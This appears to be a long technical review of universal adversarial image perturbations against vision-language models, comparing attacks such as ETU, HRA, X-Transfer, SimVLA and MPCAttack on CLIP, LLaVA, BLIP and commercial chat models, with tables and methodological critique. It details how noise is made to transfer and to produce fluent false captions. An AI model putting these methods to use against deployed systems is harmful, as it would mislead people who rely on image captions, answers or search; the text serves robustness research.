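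The authors of ETU later built a universal attack with a replaced word, HRA, and tested the noise and the word separately. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, choose the word from the training captions by measuring how much it changes the vectors of other captions. They computed the noise on CLIP's ViT-B/16. Each cell again gives text retrieval, then image retrieval:

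| Tested on | Noise only | Word only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.5 / 89.3 | 36.3 / 67.9 | 99.1 / 95.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 28.3 / 45.7 | 41.5 / 64.8 | 55.0 / 79.4 |
| ALBEF | 20.3 / 21.2 | 22.7 / 58.0 | 41.0 / 70.3 |
| TCL | 24.3 / 24.4 | 35.3 / 69.1 | 52.4 / 77.0 |

(The main results give 90.6% instead of 99.1% for text retrieval on ViT-B/16.) The noise does more damage than the word on the model it was made for, but less on the other three models. The word hurts image retrieval most because the altered caption is the whole query, whereas text retrieval only has to find any one of the image's captions.

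### Are the comparisons with image attacks fair?

In the HRA study, Zhang and colleagues compare C-PGC, which replaces a word in the text, with ETU, which leaves the text unchanged. On CLIP's ViT-B/16, the model used to make the noise, ETU is about as strong as C-PGC. It succeeds 88.5% of the time in text retrieval and 92.7% in image retrieval, compared with 88.0% and 89.7% for C-PGC. C-PGC does better when the noise is transferred to ALBEF, where its rates are 25.2% and 35.9% and ETU's are 13.1% and 17.3%. The replaced word could account for all of this difference, since HRA's word reached 22.7% and 58.0% on ALBEF without any noise. In captioning, where there is no input text to alter, ETU did slightly more damage than C-PGC.

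The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because ETU's figures repeat those of the earlier paper, for which the team had computed the noise on the test images. Other rows are unreliable. The 14 rates listed for SGA with ALBEF as the surrogate are identical to those of an ETU variant in the earlier paper, so they probably aren't SGA's results.

Fang and colleagues may have made a fairer comparison than they describe. For ETU noise computed on ALBEF and tested on CLIP's ViT-B/16, they report success rates of 23.77% and 39.20%, while the ETU paper reports 10.06% and 17.72%. A likely explanation is that Fang and colleagues replaced a word in ETU's tests too, since their higher rates are close to what one replaced word achieves. If so, the large differences between the attacks come from the noise. On MSCOCO, with noise computed on ALBEF and tested on TCL, they report text retrieval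 success rates of 82.49% for C-PGC and 27.43% for ETU. Even if ETU had no replaced word there, one word probably wouldn't account for the 55-point difference.

A clean test would compute noise with each term alone and with both, then score each version twice, once with the original captions and once with the same word replaced in them. ETU's baselines cover part of this test, and C-PGC's removal experiments cover another part on different models.

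### Distance and damage

Fang and colleagues also measured how far images and captions had moved apart. For 5,000 Flickr30K pairs, they computed the relative change in distance:

$$d_{rel}=\frac{\|f(x+\delta)-g(t')\|-\|f(x)-g(t)\|}{\|f(x)-g(t)\|}$$

The caption $t'$ has a replaced word, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The team states no unit, but the values make sense as percentages. They can't be fractions, because one of them is −1.71 and a distance can't fall by more than its full length. The formula also doesn't show whether the vectors have length 1. If they don't, a greater distance might mean only that the vectors have become longer, which doesn't affect cosines.

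Reading the values as percentages, we can set them beside the success rates of C-PGC noise computed on ALBEF:

| Tested on | Change in distance | Failed text retrievals |
|---|---|---|
| TCL | +14.95% | 62.11% |
| ALBEF | +8.83% | 90.13% |
| X-VLM | +6.09% | 20.53% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | +3.92% | 54.40% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | +3.42% | 43.10% |
| BLIP | +2.73% | 44.79% |

How far an attack pushes images and texts apart is a poor predictor of how many searches fail. In X-VLM, another model for images and text, pairs move apart more than twice as far as in BLIP, yet fewer than half as many searches fail. Part of the reason is that some models leave more room between right and wrong captions than others, and that ALBEF and TCL rank their shortlists with another encoder, which this distance doesn't measure.

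Even when two attacks are compared on the same model, the distance between images and texts explains little of the difference in their success. On ALBEF, ETU increases this distance by 8.70% and C-PGC by 8.83%, but ETU makes 68.54% of text retrievals fail, measured by recall at 5, while C-PGC makes 83.67% fail.

In two cases, the images and captions moved closer together. With GAP noise computed on BLIP, the distance fell by 1.71% on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and by 0.98% on its ResNet-101, yet 20.32% and 26.81% of text retrievals failed, respectively. The movement is small. Yang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.456 between images and captions on ViT-B/16, and a 1.71% fall in distance would raise it to about 0.475 for vectors of length 1.

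The replaced word could account for all of GAP's 20.32%, because BERT-Attack makes 27% to 30% of text retrievals fail on the same kind of encoder without touching the image. These cases therefore don't prove that noise can do harm without pushing images and texts apart, although the geometry allows it, since an image can approach its own caption and approach a wrong one even more. The 20.32% figure is also in some doubt, because the same row of GAP results appears in the tables for both Flickr30K and MSCOCO. The row probably belongs to Flickr30K, where an earlier version of the paper has very similar rates for GAP on BLIP.

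Even if the texts were unchanged and all vectors had length 1, the average distance between images and their correct captions would be an incomplete measure, because it leaves out the distances to the wrong captions.

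## Tests on models the attacker has not seen

An attack made on a surrogate can transfer to an unknown model if both encoders react strongly to the same kind of pixel pattern, because noise that contains the pattern will move the image vector a long way in each space. Transfer ought otherwise to be difficult. The two encoders put the same photograph at unrelated points, often in spaces with different numbers of dimensions, so a direction that leads away from the caption in one space has no counterpart in the other.

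Encoders may react alike because they learned from overlapping sets of web images or with the same type of loss, or because one model contains a copy of another's encoder. Huang and colleagues found traces of the training data in the noise. Universal patterns computed on ordinary CLIP encoders look like buildings with fragments of meaningless text. When they used four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on aerial photographs, the patterns looked like aerial photographs, even when the pictures used to compute them came from ImageNet.

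The effect of training losses on transfer is less clear, because the models tested also differ in other ways. In their work on HRA, Zhang and colleagues report that noise from CLIP's ViT-B/16 transfers better to other CLIP models than to ALBEF or TCL, and they attribute this partly to the different losses. But ALBEF and TCL also have different training data and take larger images, so the team had to stretch the noise from 224 to 384 pixels.

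### How X-Transfer chooses its surrogates

Noise that fools many surrogates is more likely to fool an unknown model as well, but running dozens of encoders at every step is slow. X-Transfer, the universal attack of Huang and colleagues, uses only a few per step. It draws them from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders (Base, Mid and Large) and picks 4, 8 or 16 at a time:

1. Add the current pattern to a batch of 1,024 images.
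2. Give every encoder in the pool a score and pick those with the highest scores.
3. In each of these encoders, compute the cosine similarity between the altered and the clean images, and average the results.
4. Change the pattern slightly to lower this average, then update the scores.

The method borrows the score from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts:

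$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

$R_i$ is a running average of the cosine between altered and clean images in encoder $i$. A high value means that the pattern doesn't yet fool this encoder. The root is a bonus for encoders that the program has rarely tried, with $n_i$ for the number of times it has picked encoder $i$ and $n$ for the number of all picks so far. Here is an invented example after 100 picks:

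| Encoder | Average cosine | Times picked | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 50 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.50 | 40 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.26 |

The program picks C next, although B resists the pattern better, because it has hardly tried C.

Using a pool of encoders matters more than the rule for choosing among them. With 16 encoders, the attack removed an average of 69.2% of the victims' classification accuracy when it followed the rule and 66.9% when it picked encoders at random. Using a single surrogate throughout gave 48.4%. Random picks therefore provide nearly nine tenths of the gain over one surrogate, although Huang and colleagues call the score the main driver of the attack's success. The bonus may partly explain why the rule adds so little to random picking. One pass over ImageNet takes about 1,250 steps, so the program picks each of 16 encoders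 roughly 310 times. The bonus is still about 0.23 at the end, which is large enough to spread the picks fairly evenly.

Using all 16 encoders at every step took 8.0 days on one graphics card. Picking one per step took 0.3 days, with results close to the best that this pool allowed.

### Results by pool size

Huang and colleagues tested each pattern on nine CLIP encoders, using eight image collections for zero-shot classification and MSCOCO for retrieval. The noise limit was 12/255. The success rate is the share of the original score that the attack destroys, averaged over the victims. For the older attacks, the table shows the version with the highest classification average:

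| Attack | Surrogates | Classification, average | ImageNet | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP | 1 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| ETU | 1 | 49.8 | 34.1 | 40.2 | 32.8 |
| C-PGC | 1 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 35.7 |
| Meta-UAP | 3 | 50.8 | 30.9 | 42.5 | 34.1 |
| X-Transfer objective | 1 | 48.4 | 31.2 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| X-Transfer, Base | 16 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
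| X-Transfer, Mid | 32 | 73.6 | 62.8 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| X-Transfer, Large | 64 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |

Increasing the number of surrogates from 1 to 16 adds about 21 percentage points to the classification average. Increasing it to 32 adds another 4.4 points, and increasing it to 64 adds 2.0 more. Even with the strongest pattern, ImageNet accuracy stays above a third of its original value.

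The last three rows differ in more than pool size. The larger pools also contain bigger encoders and closer relatives of the victims, and the program picks more encoders per step. None of the nine victims is in a pool. But for each of the four victims from developers other than OpenAI, the Large pool contains an encoder of the same family trained on the same data. The other five victims are OpenAI's own, and no surrogate shares their training data. Some of the gain from larger pools may therefore come from better coverage of the four non-OpenAI families.

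The attack doesn't target a particular wrong label, but it often produces the same one. With the pattern added, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classified 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images as "ray", 87.6% of CIFAR-10 images as "ship", and 76.0% of GTSRB traffic signs as "ice warning". On ImageNet, the most frequent label, "jay", accounted for only 18.0%. In the first three datasets, the pattern seems to move most images into one region of the embedding space, where a single label is nearest. The building-like shapes that people see in the pattern don't predict the label.

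AdvCLIP's rates are low, but it is a patch, so its budget is different. It is meant to attack models built on the same encoder that the attacker holds, a setting that Huang and colleagues count as white-box. Their test shows that a patch made for one CLIP encoder has almost no effect on others.

C-PGC and ETU perform almost equally well in Huang and colleagues' tests. The tests use only the noise that each attack adds to images, so C-PGC does not benefit from the word it normally replaces in the text.

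### Does transfer need the text?

X-Transfer's image-only objective, used with one surrogate, did about as well as ETU and C-PGC, which both use captions. The comparison isn't exact, because ETU and C-PGC computed their noise on OpenAI's ViT-B/16 with captioned photographs from Flickr30K, while X-Transfer used the much larger ImageNet. The choice of images can change the result by a few points. When Huang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with MSCOCO, the Base result fell from 69.2% to 65.4%. The three attacks differ by about as much, so their order is little evidence of which method is better.

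Meta-UAP is harder to explain with a theory based on text. Its surrogates are three ordinary image classifiers trained on labelled photographs without captions, yet its noise damages CLIP as much as noise computed on CLIP itself. Much of the transfer therefore seems to depend on visual patterns that all these networks have learned to detect.

A better controlled test used ETU's loss with the same pool of 16 encoders and the same selection method. The average was 48.2%, slightly below ETU's result with one surrogate and 21 points below the image-only objective's. The selection score may suit ETU poorly because ETU measures distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has a different range from the cosine. But poor selection alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the image-only objective did well even when encoders were picked at random.

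This test still doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, because ETU's loss differs from X-Transfer's in how it measures distance and processes images, as well as in its use of text. Running X-Transfer with the plain cosine similarity between image and caption added to its objective would test that effect more directly. The results do show that an attacker can get strong transfer without captions, and so can use any large collection of images.

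### A patch without a fixed size

Huang and colleagues also computed a universal patch. Instead of fixing its area, they let the program choose the mask $m$ and penalised large masks:

$$\text{cosine term}+\alpha\,\|m\|_1+\beta\,\big(TV(m)+TV(\Delta)\big)$$

Here $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of all mask values, $\Delta$ is the pattern, and $TV$ measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Mask values can lie between 0 and 1, so parts of the patch may be translucent.

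With the Base pool, the patch destroyed 49.9% of classification accuracy on average, compared with 55.9% for Mid and 96.0% for Large. The jump for Large may not be due to pool size alone, because the penalty $\alpha$ also fell, from 0.00003 for Base to 0.00002 for Mid and 0.00001 for Large. A mask that covers a whole picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a sum of 50,176, which adds 1.5 to the loss for Base but only 0.5 for Large. Replacing the entire picture can lower its cosine with the original by more than 0.5, so the penalty for the Large pool may have been too weak to keep the patch small. The 96.0% is therefore not comparable with results for a patch that covers 3% of the image.

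### Better transfer with the same objective

Other teams have kept the text and tried to improve transfer in other ways. ETU, by Zhang and colleagues, uses an objective with an image-only term and a cross-modal term, and adds two techniques to keep the noise from fitting the surrogate too closely. The first cuts out random pieces of the noise, enlarges them to full size and requires each to work as an attack. The second blends two enlarged sections of each photo, then mixes in a second photo at a fifth of the total weight.

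HRA keeps the same two terms and the data mixing but changes how it updates the noise. At each step, it combines the current gradient with the previous one and with estimates of the gradients at the next two steps. This tends to cancel out directions that suit only one batch of images and reinforces those that persist.

The table shows the noise of each method without any replaced word, computed on CLIP's ViT-B/16 with the same limit of 12/255. Each cell gives the percentage of originally correct text retrievals, then image retrievals, that fail on Flickr30K:

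| Victim | Two terms only | ETU | HRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet50 | 42.5 / 48.4 | 56.8 / 61.3 | 67.4 / 76.4 |
| CLIP ResNet101 | 35.9 / 38.5 | 52.5 / 54.3 | 65.5 / 74.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 21.8 / 31.1 | 22.6 / 33.7 | 28.3 / 45.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20.6 / 27.9 | 20.9 / 28.5 | 36.8 / 66.3 |
| ALBEF | 8.9 / 13.5 | 13.1 / 17.3 | 20.3 / 21.2 |
| TCL | 13.4 / 17.2 | 18.6 / 21.6 | 24.3 / 24.4 |

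The attacks in all three columns use the same surrogate and budget, and each has an image-only term and a cross-modal term. The large differences between them therefore come from how they search, not from a new use of text. ETU's techniques help mainly against the two ResNets and add less than a point in text retrieval against the other two Vision Transformers. HRA improves on ETU in every cell, although its 66.3 for ViT-L/14 is so far from the other values that it may be a misprint.

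In tests that included the replaced word, removing HRA's gradient averaging lowered its text-retrieval rate on ViT-L/14 from 61.8% to 39.3%. Ordinary momentum, which uses only past gradients, restored it to 59.8%. Also using future gradients helped more on ALBEF, where the rate was 41.0% with the full method, 34.1% without averaging and 36.1% with ordinary momentum. For ViT-B/16 itself, the paper reports a rate of 35.7% with ordinary momentum, no higher than replacing the word alone achieved. This is hard to believe, given how well the same noise transfers.

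HRA's comparison with AdvCLIP is also doubtful. With TCL as the surrogate, all 12 of AdvCLIP's rates on other models are identical to those of an ETU variant in the earlier paper.

Transfer between two models is often much stronger in one direction. ETU noise from ViT-B/16 makes 56.8% of text retrievals fail on CLIP's ResNet50, but noise from ResNet50 makes only 9.3% fail on ViT-B/16. Huang and colleagues also found that attacks made on ResNets did poorly against Vision Transformers, while attacks made on Vision Transformers could transfer to convolutional networks. A similar architecture doesn't guarantee success, since the noise from ViT-B/16 works far better on ResNet50 than on ViT-B/32.

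Success in retrieval doesn't always carry over to another task. Zhang and colleagues applied noise from ViT-B/16 to a version of ALBEF for visual grounding, the task of finding the object that a phrase describes. ETU lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 48.5%, and HRA to 32.9%. HRA also replaces a word in the phrase, which can remove the detail that identifies the object, so the larger drop is weak evidence that its noise is more effective.

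### Relations between images and texts

ARG-Attack, by Ye and colleagues, combines three losses. The first turns each image vector away from its original direction, the second moves the altered images towards a shared centre, and the third disrupts the matches between images and texts. The team reports that it transfers significantly better than earlier universal attacks.

The second loss makes geometric sense because images that end up at almost the same point will retrieve much the same captions, even if that point isn't especially far from the right ones. X-Transfer produces a similar collapse on some image collections, although it does not optimize for one. *MADA-Attack*, another universal attack from 2026, also reintroduces text and is based on the observation that the early steps of the search for a perturbation are decisive.

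Adding more losses doesn't always help, however. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests contrastive losses that compare matching and non-matching pairs. These mostly improved success on the surrogate and gave little or no gain on other models. The paper's attack, SimVLA, first deletes the word in each caption that is least related to the image. It then computes new noise for each image that simply lowers the image's cosine similarity with its captions. Its optimiser searches for noise whose effect is stable under small changes.

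With ALBEF as the surrogate and CLIP's Vision Transformer as the victim, SimVLA made 52.5% of text retrievals fail with noise of 2/255, compared with 32.4% for SGA. With eight times the noise, SGA reached only 47.0%. Part of SimVLA's lead probably comes from the text, because both attacks also replace a word and SimVLA chooses that word by how it affects the match with the image. On ALBEF itself, SimVLA reached 94.8%, slightly below SGA's 97.0%.

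Ren and colleagues also measured how far SGA pushes images and texts apart on the surrogate. The complete attack reached an average cosine of −0.093 and had a 32.4% success rate on the victim. Without its last stage, which changes the caption a second time, the average cosine was −0.083 and the success rate was 35.7%. The two versions differ only in the replaced word, but this is another case where greater distance on the surrogate went with less damage to the victim.

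X-Transfer's loss uses only the original image, while SimVLA's uses only the captions. Both attacks transfer better than attacks with more elaborate losses. X-Transfer can't be ranked against HRA or SimVLA because their tests use different victim models, budgets and definitions of success.

### Untargeted tests on commercial models

Developers of commercial vision-language models don't publish the models' parameters, and they usually don't publish the design of the image encoders. Yang and colleagues show one picture altered by DO-UAP that GPT-4o describes wrongly. This example shows that such an error can happen, but not how often.

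Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, provide rates. They altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures with each of six attacks and asked four commercial models for a one-sentence description. A language model then scored how similar the descriptions of the altered and original pictures were, from 0 to 1. The untargeted attack counted as successful if the score was below 0.5. The table gives the success rates in percent for five of the attacks:

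| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 7.4 | 5.1 | 36.1 | 5.5 |
| X-Transfer | 55.4 | 41.4 | 55.7 | 43.6 |
| M-Attack | 91.7 | 88.7 | 53.2 | 81.3 |
| FOA-Attack | 93.0 | 90.7 | 61.8 | 85.0 |
| MPCAttack | 98.7 | 99.2 | 66.7 | 97.6 |

X-Transfer provides the most relevant figure for purely untargeted attacks. Its single pattern, made without access to the commercial models, changed an average of 49.0% of their descriptions. The average on four open models in the same study was 56.0%, so the commercial models were only slightly more resistant.

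The other attacks compute new noise for every picture, and their high rates may not come from an untargeted objective. The same attacks also appear in the team's targeted test. The published loss of MPCAttack, the team's own method, always pulls the altered picture towards a second picture while pushing it away from the original. Its untargeted rate therefore seems to measure how often a targeted attack destroys the original description.

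The attacks' budgets also differ. MPCAttack uses 16/255, while Li and colleagues ran every other attack with its original settings, which for X-Transfer means 12/255. The success rates don't show how often two descriptions of an unaltered picture would differ, but the weakest attack, Chain of Attack, offers a rough guide. It succeeds about 5% to 7% of the time on three models but 36.1% on Claude 3.5, which suggests that many of the apparent successes on Claude are ordinary variation. X-Transfer's rate is higher than Chain of Attack's by 20 points on Claude and by 36 to 48 points on the other models.

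The ranking depends on the image set. On 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K, which Li and colleagues scored against human captions, X-Transfer averaged 46.9%, while MPCAttack fell to 54.9% and M-Attack and FOA-Attack fell to about 36%. Li and colleagues suggest that the rates fell because each photo's five captions cover more than a model's single sentence does. But that mismatch would lower the similarity scores, which would raise untargeted success. Targeted success, which needs a high score, also fell. The per-image attacks may instead have changed the descriptions less on these photographs.

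MPCAttack computes its noise on three types of surrogate: CLIP, a small vision-language model and DINOv2. In tests on open models, leaving out CLIP weakened the attack most, which fits the idea that many vision-language models use encoders with similar training. *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies two features of these models that work against transfer. Different models attend to different regions of a picture, and a model may spread one object over several overlapping vectors, so disturbing a few of them isn't enough.

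### Targeted tests on newer models

The newest model in that comparison, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. Rates for later commercial models come from targeted attacks, which try to make the model describe a chosen second picture. These rates measure something different, but they show whether noise computed on other models still affects the commercial ones. A model that describes the second picture has usually stopped describing the first.

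*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average targeted success rate of 66.7% on five models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. MPCAttack averaged about 45% on the same models. The better of two older attacks reached 25.0% on GPT-5.6-Luna, whereas Li and colleagues measured 88.0% for MPCAttack on GPT-5. Newer models may be harder to attack with older methods, but the two studies may also have used different prompts or scoring.

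These rates depend heavily on how closely the answer has to match. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at a similarity threshold of 0.9, stricter than the 0.5 that Li and colleagues used. At 0.9, its attack succeeded for 3.3% of pictures on GPT-5.2, 3.8% on GPT-5.4 and 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6. A strict threshold measures how precisely an attacker can control the answer, so these low rates don't mean that the models described the original pictures correctly.

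A single perturbation can also steer a model toward a chosen result. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) computes one perturbation per target and applies it to images not used to compute it. The attack succeeded 61.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini 2.0. X-Transfer's untargeted rates on the same two models are lower, at 55.4% and 43.6%, even though any wrong description counted as a success.

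## Effects on captions, answers and generated images

Image search and zero-shot classification fail when an image's vector crosses a boundary between two texts. Captions, answers and generated images have no such boundary, because another network produces them from the image vectors. The damage depends on which vectors that network takes as input and how its output changes when they no longer match the image.

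### One vector or many

CLIP's Vision Transformer cuts a picture into squares and computes a vector for each one. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into 14-pixel squares, gives 256 patch vectors. The encoder also computes a pooled vector, the class token, which summarises the whole picture. CLIP uses only the class token when it computes the cosine similarity between a picture and a text. LLaVA and similar vision-language models read the patch vectors instead, as *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) explains.

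A change in the pooled vector need not carry over to the patch vectors. Suppose the pooled vector were a weighted average of four patch vectors, with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Noise that moves the first patch vector by one unit moves the average by 0.7, while three quarters of what the language model reads stays the same. The reverse can happen too: if the second patch vector moves up by one unit and the third moves down by one unit, the average doesn't change. (A real encoder mixes the patches over many layers, so its pooled and patch vectors are never this independent.)

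*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares an attack on the class token with an attack on the patch vectors, assuming that each changes its own target by the same amount. It derives that the attack on the class token changes the language model's input by at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as much as the attack on the patch vectors, where $n$ is the number of patches. For 256 patches, this limit is about 0.19.

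They tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with new noise for each picture. The noise lowered the cosine similarity between altered and original vectors, so the objective was image-only. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of MSCOCO photographs and accuracy on VQAv2, a collection of questions about pictures:

| Target of the noise | CIDEr at 2/255 | CIDEr at 4/255 | Correct answers at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
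| No noise | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5% |
| Class token | 43.6 | 25.5 | 50.0% |
| Class token and patch vectors | 22.0 | 10.5 | 42.0% |
| Patch vectors | 10.8 | 7.1 | 38.4% |

The attack on the patch vectors did the most damage, as the theory predicts. But the attack on the class token still cut the caption score by 78% at 4/255, so noise that moves the pooled vector of a real encoder also disturbs many patch vectors. Attacking both did less damage than attacking the patch vectors alone, presumably because the same noise budget had to serve two purposes.

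The module between encoder and language model, the projector, could in principle filter out the change. If it is a single matrix $W$, Mei and colleagues show that it can't do so completely:

$$\|\Delta z_m\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z_v\|$$

Here $\Delta z_v$ is the change in the patch vectors, $\Delta z_m$ is the change in what the language model receives, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ scales any vector. The guarantee is weak if this factor is close to zero. LLaVA-1.5, the model in the table, has a small two-layer network instead of a single matrix, so the inequality doesn't strictly apply to it. The inequality also doesn't show whether the language model uses the part of its input that changed.

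The experiments suggest that the language model corrects very little. For comparison, Mei and colleagues ran an ensemble of attacks through all of LLaVA, using the correct captions. The ensemble lowered CIDEr to 3.1 and took an estimated 41.9 hours. The patch attack lowered CIDEr to 7.1 in 8.5 hours, without using the captions or the language model.

The attack was much weaker with Euclidean distance than with cosine similarity, lowering CIDEr only to 39.6 at 4/255. Mei and colleagues suggest that a Euclidean loss can concentrate the change in a few coordinates that the projector hardly responds to.

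### Captions under universal noise

Captioning is a cleaner test of universal noise than retrieval. A captioning model receives no text in which C-PGC or DO-UAP could replace a word, so any fall in its score comes from the noise.

Fang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested their patterns on BLIP with MSCOCO photographs:

| Noise | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
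| None | 133.3 | 39.7 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 23.8 |
| C-PGC, computed on BLIP | 62.5 | 21.2 | 19.1 | 45.5 | 13.7 |
| C-PGC, computed on TCL | 88.9 | 29.5 | 23.5 | 51.0 | 17.3 |
| C-PGC, computed on ALBEF | 92.5 | 30.1 | 23.7 | 51.2 | 17.5 |
| DO-UAP, computed on BLIP | 82.4 | 24.3 | 23.3 | 48.0 | 16.3 |

All five scores compare the machine caption with human ones. BLEU-4 counts shared phrases of up to four words, METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that the captions share in the same order, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in the captions.

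C-PGC lowered BLIP's CIDEr score by 53%, and DO-UAP lowered it by 38%. C-PGC noise made with ALBEF or TCL caused a drop about 60% as large as noise made with BLIP itself, so at least this part of C-PGC's transfer doesn't depend on the replaced word.

In retrieval on Flickr30K, the two attacks ranked in the opposite order from captioning. With BLIP as both surrogate and victim, DO-UAP made 88.3% of text retrievals fail and C-PGC 80.6%. On MSCOCO, the source of the captioned photographs, C-PGC made 95.8% fail and DO-UAP 88.4%. The choice of images may therefore explain more of the reversal than the change of task does.

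An average CIDEr of 62.5 could mean that BLIP described nearly half of the photographs as well as before and the rest completely wrongly, or that all the captions became somewhat worse. The difference would matter to someone who relies on the captions.

### What the wrong captions look like

Failed captions are often fluent descriptions of a different scene. In an example from Yang and colleagues, BLIP describes a photograph of a kitchen as "a book with a picture of a man in a suit and tie". The noise doesn't alter the part of the model that turns vectors into sentences, so the caption still reads normally, and a reader who can't see the picture has no reason to doubt it.

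Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *I See Dead People*, had found similar errors in an older captioning model, ViT-GPT2. Their attack used only the image encoder, not the part of the model that writes the captions. It lowered the cosine similarity between the altered and original image vectors and penalised large changes to the picture. The encoder had learned from labelled photographs rather than captions, so the model had no shared embedding space. In one example, the model described an altered image of Grant Wood's painting *American Gothic*, which shows a man and a woman, as a table covered with stuffed animals.

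Lapid and Sipper measured the damage with a CLIP score, the cosine between a CLIP model's embeddings of an image and a text. The average over 1,000 images fell from 0.273 to 0.166 with noise of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 13/255. It fell from 0.314 to 0.155 at 0.1 and from 0.279 to 0.182 at 0.2, so more noise didn't always lower the score more. They suggest that visible distortions make the model less likely to give a wrong description.

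A flaw in the comparison may be a better explanation. The scores before the attack shouldn't depend on noise size, yet they range from 0.273 to 0.364 over the four noise budgets tested. With 1,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.03, chance would explain differences of only a few thousandths. The images or the scoring method must have differed between budgets, so the results are poor evidence about the effect of noise size.

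Some models describe the disturbance instead of inventing a scene. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a photograph of a child on a swing in a forest. After they added their noise, the model described a "surreal, dream-like composition" with doll-like figures, distorted details and possible digital manipulation. It still mentioned the rays of light, but no longer the swing or the forest. This reply is vague and partly wrong, but unlike with the kitchen caption, a reader can tell from it that there is a problem with the image.

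### What the text scores miss

Word-based scores don't distinguish between these failures. A caption that describes distortion shares few phrases with the human captions, so its CIDEr score is about as low as that of a confident description of the wrong scene. A true but vague caption, such as "a room with some things in it", would also score poorly, because CIDEr gives little weight to common phrases.

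ROUGE-L has the opposite weakness. One human caption for the kitchen photograph is "a kitchen with two windows and two metal sinks". BLIP's caption about the book contains three of those nine words, "a", "with" and "and", in the same order, though it describes something completely different. This helps explain why C-PGC lowered ROUGE-L by only 24% but CIDEr by 53%. SPICE comes closest to measuring factual accuracy, but it gives no credit for a true detail that no human caption mentions.

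A CLIP score avoids comparing words but relies on another model. If an evaluator computes the score on the altered picture, the noise may change the score as well as the caption. Comparing the new caption with the original picture would avoid this problem, but a low score could still come from either a false caption or a vague one.

### Answers to questions

Huang and colleagues applied the X-Transfer patterns to four vision-language models, none of whose image encoders had served as surrogates. Each cell gives the percentage of the original score that an attack destroyed, first for captions of MSCOCO photographs (measured by CIDEr), then for answers in OK-VQA, whose questions also require general knowledge. For the older attacks, the table shows the best result among their versions:

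| Victim | AdvCLIP | C-PGC | ETU | X-Transfer objective, 1 surrogate | X-Transfer, 64 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | −0.9 / 0.3 | 19.9 / 13.4 | 22.9 / 13.3 | 34.1 / 20.5 | 53.3 / 28.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | −0.3 / 0.7 | 7.5 / 9.7 | 17.2 / 11.7 | 9.4 / 17.8 | 29.6 / 31.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4.6 / 0.3 | 12.1 / 6.0 | 11.9 / 6.3 | 12.3 / 6.2 | 28.6 / 17.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 5.5 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 17.2 | 8.5 / 15.1 | 18.9 / 22.7 | 64.1 / 53.7 |

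On average, the strongest pattern reduced the caption score by 44% and the answer score by 33%. The same pattern reduced the text-retrieval score on CLIP encoders by 72%. One likely reason for the difference is that X-Transfer moves CLIP's pooled vector, while vision-language models usually use patch vectors.

A larger pool of surrogates also strengthens attacks on captioning more than attacks on classification. Increasing the pool from 16 to 64 surrogates raised the average loss of caption score from 32% to 44%, and the average loss of classification accuracy from 69% to 76%.

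C-PGC and ETU use captions in their objectives, but this gave them no consistent advantage here. The image-only objective with one surrogate did more damage than either in six of the eight comparisons and clearly fell behind only on LLaVA's captions. AdvCLIP's patch had almost no effect, as in the tests on other CLIP encoders.

Mei and colleagues found a larger difference between captions and answers. At 4/255, their patch attack lowered CIDEr on MSCOCO by an average of 94.5% over three models. Accuracy fell by 75.7% on TextVQA, where the model has to read words in the picture, but by 45.2% on VQAv2. They attribute the difference to attention, which measures how strongly each output word draws on each part of the input. LLaVA's average attention to the image vectors is 0.10 when it writes a caption and 0.08 when it answers a question. Its attention to the instruction is 0.35 for captions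 and 0.47 for answers.

This difference in attention to the image is small, and guessing could explain as much of the gap in accuracy between the two benchmarks. The wording of a question often makes one answer likely, so LLaVA might score close to 38.4% on VQAv2 without seeing the picture. TextVQA answers are harder to guess, which would explain why accuracy fell further there.

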